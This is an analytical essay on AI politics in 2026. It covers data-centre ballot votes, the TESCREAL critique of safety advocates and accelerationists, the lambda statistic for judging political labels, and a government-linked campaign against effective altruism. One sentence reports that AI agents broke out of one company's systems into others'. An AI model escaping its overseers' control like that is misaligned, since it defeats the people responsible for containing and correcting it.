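On the same day as the congressional elections, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by Gage's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Merchant (2026) writes in *A generative election* that all but one of the measures halted, suspended or banned data centres, but the news report he quotes describes a wider range. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, still lets developers build but sets conditions for large operators that want tax breaks.

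People also oppose data centres for different reasons. Many residents worry about electricity bills and water. AI populists see a chance to gain influence over the industry, because companies that can't get permission to build have to negotiate. People who fear superintelligence may welcome anything that slows the growth of computing power, though a ban in one town does little to slow it if the company builds in the next county.

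These reasons appeal to people in both parties. Gage's September guide reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose having a data centre nearby. They also divide usual allies. Building trades unions want the construction jobs, while the teachers' union that helps fund Guardrails has joined the side opposing them in the wider fight over AI. Even some AI populists think data centres are the wrong issue to attach to AI regulation.

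Local cooperation can be effective. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. But residents have less reason to work together once the developer leaves, and people who united over their electricity bills may disagree about testing AI models or protecting jobs. The 40 votes show that similar but separate alliances formed in many places.

Turning local opposition into a national coalition would be harder than the ballot results suggest. On Newsweek's scorecard, which runs from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), the average Republican and Democrat in the outgoing Congress were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A Republican voter who opposed a data centre nearby was therefore likely to have a representative who supported building them.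 Some of those representatives lost in November, and the rest now have a reason to reconsider.

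## Testing the claim that both sides share one ideology

Donations and votes show who worked together in 2026, but not whether accelerationists and safety advocates share an ideology. Gebru and Torres argue that they do, and that this ideology is a central reason companies are trying to build AGI. Torres introduced their acronym for it, TESCREAL, to general readers in June 2023 in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The two published the full argument in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

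### The seven ideologies and what joins them

The letters stand for seven movements and beliefs, roughly in the order they appeared. The names and summaries below follow Globaia's simplified digest of the paper for a general audience.

| Ideology | Beginnings | Central idea | People named in the digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word popularised in 1957; movement from the late 1980s | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier, longer-lived "posthumans" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, Max More |
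| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order should grow without limit, through technology and free markets | More, Tom Morrow, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast to comprehend | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters most | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin |
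| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should calculate how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Bostrom, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | The far future matters more than almost anything happening now | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Hilary Greaves, Elon Musk |

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises four reasons Gebru and Torres give for treating these ideologies as one bundle. First, the ideologies descend from transhumanism and their communities overlap. Second, they share an account of how history ends, in which AGI brings either utopia or extinction. Third, discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ are widespread among their followers. Fourth, they have very rich sympathisers, including Musk, Thiel, Altman and Andreessen, and current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

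Gebru and Torres write that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". Their claim is about what drives the race to build AGI, and it could be true even if most engineers had never heard of Extropianism.

Gebru and Torres trace the link to eugenics through transhumanism. They describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and its supporters wanted people with supposedly good traits to have more children and the "unfit" to have none. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. Julian Huxley connects the two waves because he popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

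Gebru and Torres also have more recent evidence. In the 1990s, Bostrom sent the Extropian mailing list a message claiming that Black people were less intelligent. He has since apologised for the message and repudiated it, though Torres complains that he never withdrew the claim itself. His 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than others. According to a former effective altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that took points away from people with an ordinary IQ.

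### How one goal can produce two sides

Torres traces the quarrel to believers in an AGI utopia who began to worry, as AGI came closer, that it might kill everyone instead. Because longtermists give so much weight to future lives, many want to be very sure that AGI is safe before anyone builds it, according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Accelerationists think the arguments that AGI could cause disaster are unscientific and see no reason to wait.

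Two sides with the same values can disagree about whether to build AGI now if they estimate the risks differently. Suppose both value a good future at 100 and extinction at 0, and subtract 1 for a long delay. If building AGI now carries a 95% risk of extinction and waiting would cut that to 50%, building now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 49. If the risk is 1% now and 0.5% later, building now is worth 99 and waiting is worth 98.5. Yudkowsky's view is close to the first case and Andreessen's to the second.

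So rivals could share a goal. But the calculation also works if the 100 stands only for the lives of people now on Earth, with no posthumans or distant galaxies. Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence beyond the quarrel over speed to show that the shared goal is the one they describe.

### The evidence for a common source

Some of that evidence comes from the companies' histories. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism (EA), and Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Goertzel, a cosmist and former Extropian, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence".

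Yudkowsky's words are stronger evidence for the claim than shared investors are. In 2023, someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there’s still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Even when imagining the death of most of humanity, he was thinking about expansion into space, which is what Torres says the two sides have in common.

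Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community that grew up around the website LessWrong, is a sharp critic of the acronym but accepts part of the case for it. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise seem to agree on very little, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and equal laws. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out such background assumptions to outsiders.

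Torres also used to belong to these communities. They wrote about AI and the future alongside well-known transhumanists in the early 2010s and now call themself an "ardent apostate". Former members often know what people in a group say to each other, but they also have a reason to emphasise the worst of what they left.

### Restatements in 2026

The argument has recently become more religious in tone. Torres told Religion News Service that the quarrels between doomers and accelerationists are family disputes among people "who share most everything else". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compared the two sides to sects or denominations. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) points to the creed-like style of Andreessen's manifesto, in which "We believe in evolution" appears twice.

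The comparison helps explain why the disputes are so bitter, but it is weak evidence about what people believe, since many political manifestos sound like creeds. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, which few people would consider sinister.

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) goes further than the original paper. She describes an "AI cult" whose members expect to upload their minds and welcome posthuman successors. She groups it with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic current, and calls the combination "technofascism". She says the cult ultimately aims to automate away human labour and autonomy and to replace democracy with rule by a few very rich men. Some of her colleagues in civil society dislike the acronym, so she is happy to use other names, such as Adam Becker's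 "ideology of technological salvation".

Musk is her main example, and she gives reasons to fear his power. But the bundle fits safety advocates less well as it gets wider. PauseAI wants AI development under democratic control, and Yudkowsky wants governments to agree a treaty. These policies might fail or do harm, but it is hard to see them as steps towards rule by billionaires.

### Whether the acronym alleges a conspiracy

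Eli Sennesh and James Hughes published the best-known left-wing criticism of the claim in June 2023, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They argued that critics were treating varied traditions as a single toxic plot by Silicon Valley elites, and that "each philosophy has a progressive political wing that has been ignored". Hughes, a sociologist, is himself an example, since he has long supported both human enhancement and a strong welfare state. He and Sennesh agreed with some of the criticisms of the billionaires, but wanted the left to develop its own ideas about the future.

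Defenders of the claim reply that the overlaps are documented. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in several of these movements, often as founders, and the evidence comes largely from published books, public mailing lists and known donations. A conspiracy theory requires people to be secretly carrying out a plan, and putting people in an unflattering category doesn't accuse them of that. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AI don't realise how close they are to the TESCREAL bundle.

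This answers the charge of conspiracy theory but not the complaint about lumping people together. In Globaia's digest, 13 of the 18 people appear under only one ideology. Of the other five, More links two early forms of transhumanism, and MacAskill and Ord link effective altruism with longtermism, which grew out of it. Only Yudkowsky connects the early movements to rationalism, and only Bostrom connects them to effective altruism and longtermism. The digest leaves out some ties, such as Goertzel's to Extropianism, so the full network is denser. Still, much of the evidence that the seven ideologies belong together comes from the affiliations of two unusually well-connected men.

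Torres's definitions may overstate how many people are TESCREALists. The Truthdig essay first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Under the second definition, an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and reads LessWrong would probably qualify. Torres also says that Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are just variations of transhumanism, which makes it easy to be linked to two ideologies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists despite never having met one.

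Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the framework is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder" and that some anger is justified. Lazar's point about history is more serious because it affects how much the framework can explain.

### Whether common ancestry means common aims

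People can inherit a tool or an idea and drop the purpose it once served, so the origins of a group's ideas can't show on their own what its members want today. For example, Field's survey used correlation to find clusters in experts' beliefs about AI. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed that statistic, but using it doesn't make the survey an exercise in eugenics.

Intellectual ancestry is better evidence when the inherited idea still affects decisions. A scoring system that marks people down for an average IQ would be a good example, although the Centre for Effective Altruism is only known to have tested one. Such a system would be a reason to worry about how effective altruists hire and promote people, but it would not show whether they wanted a pause in AI development.

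People can also construct an unflattering ancestry for almost any view. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post by a defender of effective altruism, does this to Gebru and Torres by tracing their language about utopia and apocalypse to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments over determinism and Christian ideas of the millennium. That history shouldn't discredit their criticism, and by the same reasoning Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society shouldn't discredit a safety researcher.

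The goal of building human-level AI also has origins outside transhumanism. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal, cite a 1955 research proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and others as an early statement of it. That was two years before Huxley popularised "transhumanism" and more than thirty years before the Extropians organised. Transhumanists didn't invent the goal, but they may have revived it when most researchers considered it an embarrassment, which would still be important to its history.

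DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, quotes Torres's conclusion that effective altruists' and e/acc supporters' visions of the future are "more or less identical". Both groups imagine a civilisation spread across many galaxies. But an early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", while Brennan calls Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met. Freeden would ask which concepts each ideology can't give up. Yudkowsky seems unable to give up the survival of people and what they value, whereas Verdon can.

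Torres would say this difference is smaller than it looks, because the humans in Yudkowsky's preferred future might have uploaded or redesigned minds, and Torres counts replacing humanity with such beings as extinction. Brennan thinks an upload with a person's memories, personality and preferences could still be that person. If Torres is right about personal identity, Yudkowsky and Verdon both hope for a future in which humans have died out. But if Brennan is right, Yudkowsky wants everyone now alive to have the chance to survive, whereas Verdon would accept a future without them. The claim that the two sides have the same ultimate aim therefore depends heavily on a question about personal identity that documents can't settle.

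### Whether membership predicts a person's demands

If the bundle were an ideology in the ordinary political sense, knowing that someone belonged to it should help us guess which laws they support. That is difficult with the people Gebru and Torres name. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, while Andreessen opposes any slowdown in AI development. Buterin would speed up defensive technology and keep a way to restrict computing power in an emergency. Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause and founded a competing AI company within months.

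Thiel was a major funder of Yudkowsky's institute in its early years. But in lectures in 2025, according to press reports of leaked recordings, he suggested that the Antichrist might be someone like Yudkowsky who wants to stop science.

Yudkowsky's career is a better test because it follows one person. In 2000 he called the singularity "a good thing" that people should help to bring about, and founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to do so. He later concluded that a superintelligence would probably be lethal, and the same organisation, now called MIRI, campaigns for a ban. By Torres's account he belonged to the bundle throughout. His demand changed because he revised his forecast of what a superintelligence would do.

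The bundle also fails to distinguish its members from its critics. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky than to most academics. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes to enforce a treaty, but Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce Torres's moratorium without a similar threat. Torres could reply that many treaties rely on trade penalties and inspections, though a country determined to build AGI might ignore those.

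In *TESCREAL*, an entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, Torres argues that the bundle of ideologies implies a duty to build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it, because without AGI there will probably be no utopia. This is a fair description of the position of a company such as Anthropic, at least until its recent calls for a slower pace. It poorly describes MIRI, which wants nobody to build superintelligence for decades, and it leaves out e/acc supporters who don't much care whether humans keep control.

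Membership may still predict how much a person cares about AI. People who think AGI will decide the fate of the universe are unlikely to be indifferent about it, and many have taken positions at the extremes. A journalist who learned that a donor was a longtermist could reasonably guess that the donor had strong views on AI, but would have to ask what those views were.

### Whether a shared forecast shows a shared ideology

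Doomers and accelerationists often agree that AI will transform the world within years. Maréchal sees this expectation as part of the belief system, and its wide acceptance as a sign of how far the cult's conclusions have spread. In *AI hype is steering EU policy off course*, Shrishak similarly urges policymakers to stop using "unscientific" talk of AGI and superintelligence, arguing that rules based on speculation don't help people already affected by technology companies.

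A belief is good evidence that someone belongs to the bundle only if few outsiders hold it. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 belong to the bundle, and 90 of those 100 expect transformative AI soon. If only 1% of the other 900 agree, there are 99 believers, and 91% of them belong. If 30% of the others come to agree while the members' views stay the same, there are 360 believers, and only 25% of them belong. These figures are invented because no survey has measured the real ones.

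When Extropians discussed superintelligence on their mailing list in the 1990s, outsiders had little reason to expect it soon. By late 2026, AI agents had broken out of one company's systems and into others', and Anthropic had warned investors that AI might soon speed up its own development dramatically. In September's open letter, as reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, AI company staff wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Companies have an interest in saying so, but someone who has never read Bostrom can now come to expect rapid change by looking at what the systems do.

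Military planners already take the possibility of AGI seriously. Officials believe it would greatly strengthen surveillance, weapons research and cyberattacks, and could help a country disable an enemy's nuclear arsenal, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. They want to reach AGI before a rival does, which is an old motive in weapons policy and doesn't require believing in posthumans.

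The table separates the forecast from the demand. "Soon" here means within roughly a decade or two, and "in the bundle" follows Torres's usage.

| | Wants advanced AI slowed or tightly restrained | Does not want it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Expects transformative AI soon | In the bundle: Yudkowsky, Tallinn. Outside it: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | In the bundle: Kurzweil, Verdon. Outside it: the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
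| Doubts it, or expects slower and more ordinary change | In the bundle: no obvious figure. Outside it: Gebru, Maréchal | In the bundle: Andreessen, though his forecast is disputed. Outside it: Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

Hinton and Bengio had spent decades developing neural networks before they became worried about AI's risks. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Gebru wants developers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for well-defined tasks, which they can test properly.

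Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked at Princeton, described AI as a "normal technology" in a 2025 essay. They compare it to electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because factories and other institutions had to reorganise around it. They support regulation of particular uses and better defences against misuse, but oppose drastic limits on who may develop AI, which they think would concentrate power. The speed of AI research in 2026 casts some doubt on their forecast, though most of their argument is about how quickly people adopt inventions.

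Whether Andreessen shares an ideology with safety advocates depends on how one reads a few statements. In 2024, Brennan wrote that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expected the future to become strange very quickly. In 2026, Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while many safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or give people immortality. Andreessen has also written that AI could cure all diseases and help achieve interstellar travel, and for a while his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList". He may have used the word to mock his critics, in which case it isn't evidence of which forecast he believes.

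A few hand-picked names can show that all four positions exist, but not how many people hold each. Still, each position includes someone outside the bundle, and at least two include bundle members, so neither a person's forecast nor their demand shows whether they hold the ideology. A better test would be what they hope for. Someone who hopes for a posthuman civilisation in space shares a good deal with Kurzweil, whereas Hinton can expect superhuman machines and wish they weren't coming.

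### What the bundle explains, and what it misses

This bundle of beliefs helps explain people who seem inconsistent on a simple scale from fast to slow. Tallinn has funded campaigns against racing to superintelligence and has also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. His choices are easier to understand if he thinks AGI will determine humanity's future and wants careful people to influence it in every way they can. The same belief helps explain why several companies were founded to build AGI more safely than others would.

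The claim that both sides share one ideology also explains why opponents can be so close socially. Brennan has regularly been to parties where about half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity to extinction. If the two sides were simply hostile, they would have no reason to attend the same parties. The claim also helps AI ethicists explain why both sides can seem uninterested in a biased benefits system or an underpaid data worker, which look minor compared with the fate of the universe.

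But most of the political conflict in 2026 involved people outside the family. The bundle does little to explain why residents vote against a data centre, teachers' unions fund attack advertisements or senators defend states' rights. It is also a poor explanation for why investors want one light federal law, because the prospect of profit is enough. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit and says the ideology is the other part of the explanation.

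Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for past harms. This can happen, but safety advocates have also written laws that bind those companies, including the one that made Alex Bores a target of Leading the Future. The network's donors evidently didn't expect his kind of safety advocacy to protect the companies. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that a law aimed mainly at future catastrophes does little for someone an AI system has already wrongly denied a loan.

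As a causal account, the argument is strongest for the years around 2010 to 2015, when investors had little commercial reason to fund AGI and believers helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI. It is weaker for 2026, when Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also say they are pursuing AGI. They may have borrowed the goal from American laboratories, but they have their own commercial and national reasons to keep pursuing it. If every longtermist and transhumanist left the industry, the race would probably continue because the companies would still have customers, shareholders and foreign competitors.

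## Deciding when a single label misleads

TESCREAL is one of many labels that put rivals in the same group, which critics call lumping. The case against lumping applies to "accelerationist" and "AI safety advocate" too. It has three premises:

1. People under the label differ in what they want or how they try to get it.
2. A fair judgement of them depends on those differences.
3. Readers who see the label tend to infer one member's views from another's.

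Critics of lumping conclude that the label misleads.

### When the premises fail

In some groups, members mostly agree on the point being reported. PauseAI's main demand is a halt to training the most powerful systems, so a reporter can write that its members want a halt without misrepresenting many of them.

In other cases the members differ in ways that don't matter. When the Senate voted on whether states could keep enforcing their AI laws, anyone counting votes needed to know how many senators would say yes, not whether they cared about musicians or states' rights. Their reasons would have mattered as soon as someone offered a compromise that protected only the musicians.

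Readers also don't always generalise from one member to another. Few people who learn that Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon both signed the Statement on Superintelligence will assume that Hinton shares Bannon's views on immigration.

However, all three premises hold for many political labels. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* is about the split between the Tech Right and populists such as Bannon, but from the title, a reader might expect Trump's supporters in general to have come round to AI safety.

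The argument also doesn't show that a label misleads, because readers who infer one member's views from another's may be right.

### The case against two camps

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues against treating AI ethics and AI safety as two opposing camps. People also disagree about whether intelligence can be measured, whether AI companies' power is undemocratic and whether open models will become dangerous. Their answers may correlate with the divide between ethics and safety, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Both the left and the right include people who take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

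Bristow and her or his colleagues' main worry is practical.

One paper warns that people could sort themselves into two exclusive groups, as happened over climate change and Covid. Sorting makes stereotypes easier to believe and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side is persuasive because nobody expected it, such as a safety researcher who publicly calls biased hiring software a serious problem. The concern is plausible, but the evidence comes from other conflicts, and the paper doesn't measure sorting among AI researchers.

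Bristow and colleagues accept that safety researchers generally consider uncontrollable AI more likely than ethicists do. Safety researchers also tend to want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethicists give priority to people who already bear most of the burdens. So a person's field helps us guess some of their views.

The paper also shows how hard its own advice is to follow. It attributes accusations to "Ethics" and "Alignment" and withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check whether a given accusation came from one blogger or from most of a field.

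The paper borrows a more useful distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. A concept is a general idea, such as justice, and a conception is one detailed interpretation of it. Someone can support the concept of AI safety but reject a conception in which AGI is the turning point of human history. Criticism of that conception still matters to the whole field if most of the money goes to people who hold it.

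### Three ways to pair three groups

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who mainly sides with AI safety, finds in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that people have paired AI ethics advocates, AI safety advocates and accelerationists in every possible way.

In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI poses no existential risk. Their opponents were Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Häggström groups ethicists with safety advocates against accelerationists on whether companies should proceed cautiously, but Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists because they share intellectual roots.

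Each pairing can be accurate on one question but misleading on another. Mitchell doubted that AI will kill everyone, and a viewer of the debate might have concluded that she also wanted companies left alone, which doesn't follow.

Häggström once found Torres's pairing of safety advocates with accelerationists absurd, but now grants it some support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and kept racing to build more powerful AI. Many safety advocates also avoided talk of slowing AI down until about 2022, for fear of looking like Luddites. Häggström still rejects the inference that advocates of a slowdown will join the accelerationists once they think AI is safe. That prediction may be right about people who want superintelligence eventually, but it is probably wrong about Dan Hendrycks, who wants humans to stay in charge permanently.

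He also accuses Gebru and Torres of shortening a quotation from Hinton to fit their argument. Hinton had said that AI replacing humans as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than discrimination. They left out his last fourteen words, in which he said discrimination was happening now and needed urgent action. Without those words, Hinton sounds much more like the stereotype of a safety advocate who doesn't care about present harms.

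Häggström also lumps people together. He suggests that many AI ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction because they see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and a danger to everyone doesn't fit that view. He calls this explanation speculative. To support it, he would need to show that ethicists with this outlook dismiss the risk more often than other ethicists do.

His evidence on rivalry is better. He cites a study which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after extinction risk made headlines in spring 2023, although ethicists often complain that talk of extinction takes attention from their work. He also cites an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Neither result is conclusive, partly because new AI models were raising interest in the whole subject at the time.

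### What a label predicts

A label helps us guess only the traits that differ between the groups it separates. If most accelerationists support a bill and most safety advocates oppose it, the label helps us guess a person's position on the bill, but it doesn't help us guess their motive if both groups have much the same mix of motives.

A statistic called lambda measures how much a label helps. Goodman and Kruskal (1954), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, developed it from an earlier proposal by Louis Guttman. Suppose we have to guess something about people chosen at random, first without knowing their labels and then knowing them. Lambda is the share of our errors that the label removes:

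λ = (errors without the label − errors with the label) ÷ errors without the label

The table gives invented figures for 100 people.

| | Accelerationists | Safety advocates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for federal preemption | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Votes against it | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Main motive: people now alive | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Main motive: the far future | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Main motive: who holds power | 12 | 12 | 24 |

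Without labels, we would get 50 of the 100 votes wrong whichever way we guessed. With them, we would make 10 errors by guessing that accelerationists vote for the bill and safety advocates vote against it. Lambda is (50 − 10) ÷ 50, or 0.8.

Without labels, our best single guess about motives would be wrong 62 times. With labels, we would guess "people now alive" for accelerationists and "the far future" for safety advocates, and be wrong 30 times in each group. Lambda is (62 − 60) ÷ 62, or about 0.03, so the label barely helps us predict motives, even though it predicts the vote very well.

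Lambda can be zero even when two groups differ. Suppose 20 of the 50 accelerationists would accept AI replacing humanity, compared with 5 of the 50 safety advocates. The best guess for anyone in either group is still "no", so knowing the label doesn't reduce errors, even though accelerationists are four times as likely to accept replacement. A writer could truthfully report that difference and still be wrong to assume that a particular accelerationist would accept it. Goodman and Kruskal didn't consider this a flaw, because they designed lambda to measure only how much a label helps with prediction.

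The result also depends on the sizes of the groups. If 90 of the 100 people were accelerationists and each group still voted nine to one, we would make 18 errors without labels and 10 with them, and lambda would fall to 0.44. A label that helps us guess votes in a divided legislature may therefore help much less with a group of investors who are mostly accelerationists.

Merging groups can change the result completely. In a hypothetical sample of 25 accelerationists who want no new rules, 25 people who want a ban on superintelligence, 25 ethicists who want rules against discrimination and 25 careful builders who want safety testing, four separate labels would predict every demand, so lambda would be 1. If a pollster instead called the last three groups "safety advocates" and asked only who wants a ban, 25 of the 75 safety advocates would say yes and everyone else would say no. The best guess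 about anyone would then be "no", with or without the label, and lambda would be 0. For this reason, Goodman and Kruskal warn that any claim of association should specify how the researcher defined the classes.

A good division also has to predict the views of people we didn't use to draw it up. Among the people already counted, dividing a label can never lower lambda, because we could always ignore the division and guess as before. If we gave all 100 people their own label, lambda would be 1, but we would have learned nothing about the next person we met.

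### Who gains from lumping

In September 2026, treating different groups as one camp became a political tactic. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, his warnings about AI reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Amodei then published an essay calling for a slower pace.

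Within a week, senior figures in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). On 16 September, an X account linked to the Department of War posted that America "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies also set out to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

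An official who ties every warning about AI to effective altruism, an unpopular movement, doesn't have to answer the warnings separately, even though many of the people giving them have never been effective altruists.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) groups developers, donors, journalists and organisations that test models into one "blob". One reason it gives for distrusting METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. Her views on immigration would be relevant only if they affected METR's test results. The article's better point is that investors in AI laboratories also support institutions that assess those laboratories, a possible conflict of interest that readers can check.

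In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues more broadly that AI laboratories and "doomers" share an almost religious belief in superintelligence, and that their proposals would give an unaccountable monopoly control of the technology. This is a serious objection to a plan that lets a few approved companies continue, but a weaker one to MIRI's plan, under which nobody would build superintelligence. Enforcing such a ban would also require a lot of power, though.

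AI executives can also benefit from being grouped with independent researchers under one label. Legum (2026) notes in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Musk joined other executives in calling for "AI safety", and finds no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. An executive who adopts the label may gain some of the trust that independent researchers have earned, without accepting the limits those researchers want.

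### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted them. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned and rose sharply afterwards.

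Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the administration, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the White House-linked *All-In* podcast. Another was Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that doesn't disclose its donors. But Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few critics, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

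Johnston concludes that industry insiders and political groups were responsible for much of the campaign. His data support the claim that they took part, but are weaker evidence of how much of the backlash they caused. He searched for words he associated with the attacks, so he would have missed critics who used other words. His sample also can't show how common such attacks were among everyone discussing AI. People who disagree with a famous resignation also tend to say so in the same week, even if no one coordinates them.

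Johnston also has an interest in the answer. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where the analysis appeared. He does report the accounts that don't fit his explanation, and he acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI. Someone with no stake in the dispute could check his explanation by running similar searches for attacks on AI companies over the same weeks and comparing the funding behind the two sets.

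Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, provides stronger evidence of organisation. It reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns apparently went through Urban Legend, a marketing company. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. Unlike posting on the same day, payment requires an arrangement, though payment records would be needed to confirm that the influencers were paid.

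### Whether "accelerationist" works the same way

Safety advocates sometimes use "accelerationist" just as loosely. Häggström applies it to Andreessen, LeCun and the economist Tyler Cowen, and says accelerationists tend to want companies free to race ahead without cumbersome safety standards. That describes Andreessen well, but it fits LeCun less well because he has accepted regulation of products while opposing limits on research.

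"Accelerationist" is a milder insult than "doomer", partly because e/acc's founders chose it for themselves. Critics of AI companies more often lump their opponents together as "the industry" or "Big Tech". In Levine's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, one commenter attributes opposition to AI safety to "naked commercial interests" and an ideological dislike of responsibility. That may be true of some lobbyists, but not of Narayanan and Kapoor, who fear concentrated power.

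Nobody has counted how often each side does this, and Johnston searched for attacks in only one direction. The clearest difference in September 2026 was that official government accounts joined the attack on effective altruism. Accelerationists faced no comparable government campaign, and the administration largely agreed with them about regulation.

### How splitting misleads

People can also divide a group too finely. Treating the 80 influencers as separate voices would have suggested that dozens of people had reached the same opinion independently, when one marketing company had probably arranged the posts. Gage found in September that four people and one company had supplied 99% of Leading the Future's disclosed money. Describing its Democratic and Republican arms as separate movements would hide their shared funding. The same problem arises when several safety organisations with the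 same funder praise the same bill.

Splitting a label can also excuse allies. According to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*, a 20-year-old who threw a Molotov cocktail in an attack on Sam Altman had joined a PauseAI Discord server and written about existential risk. Organisers aren't responsible for someone's crimes just because that person joined their chat server. But safety advocates can't rule out responsibility by saying that no real safety advocate is violent, because that would make the group innocent by definition. Whether the organisers bear any responsibility depends on what they knew, what they had said about violence and how they responded.

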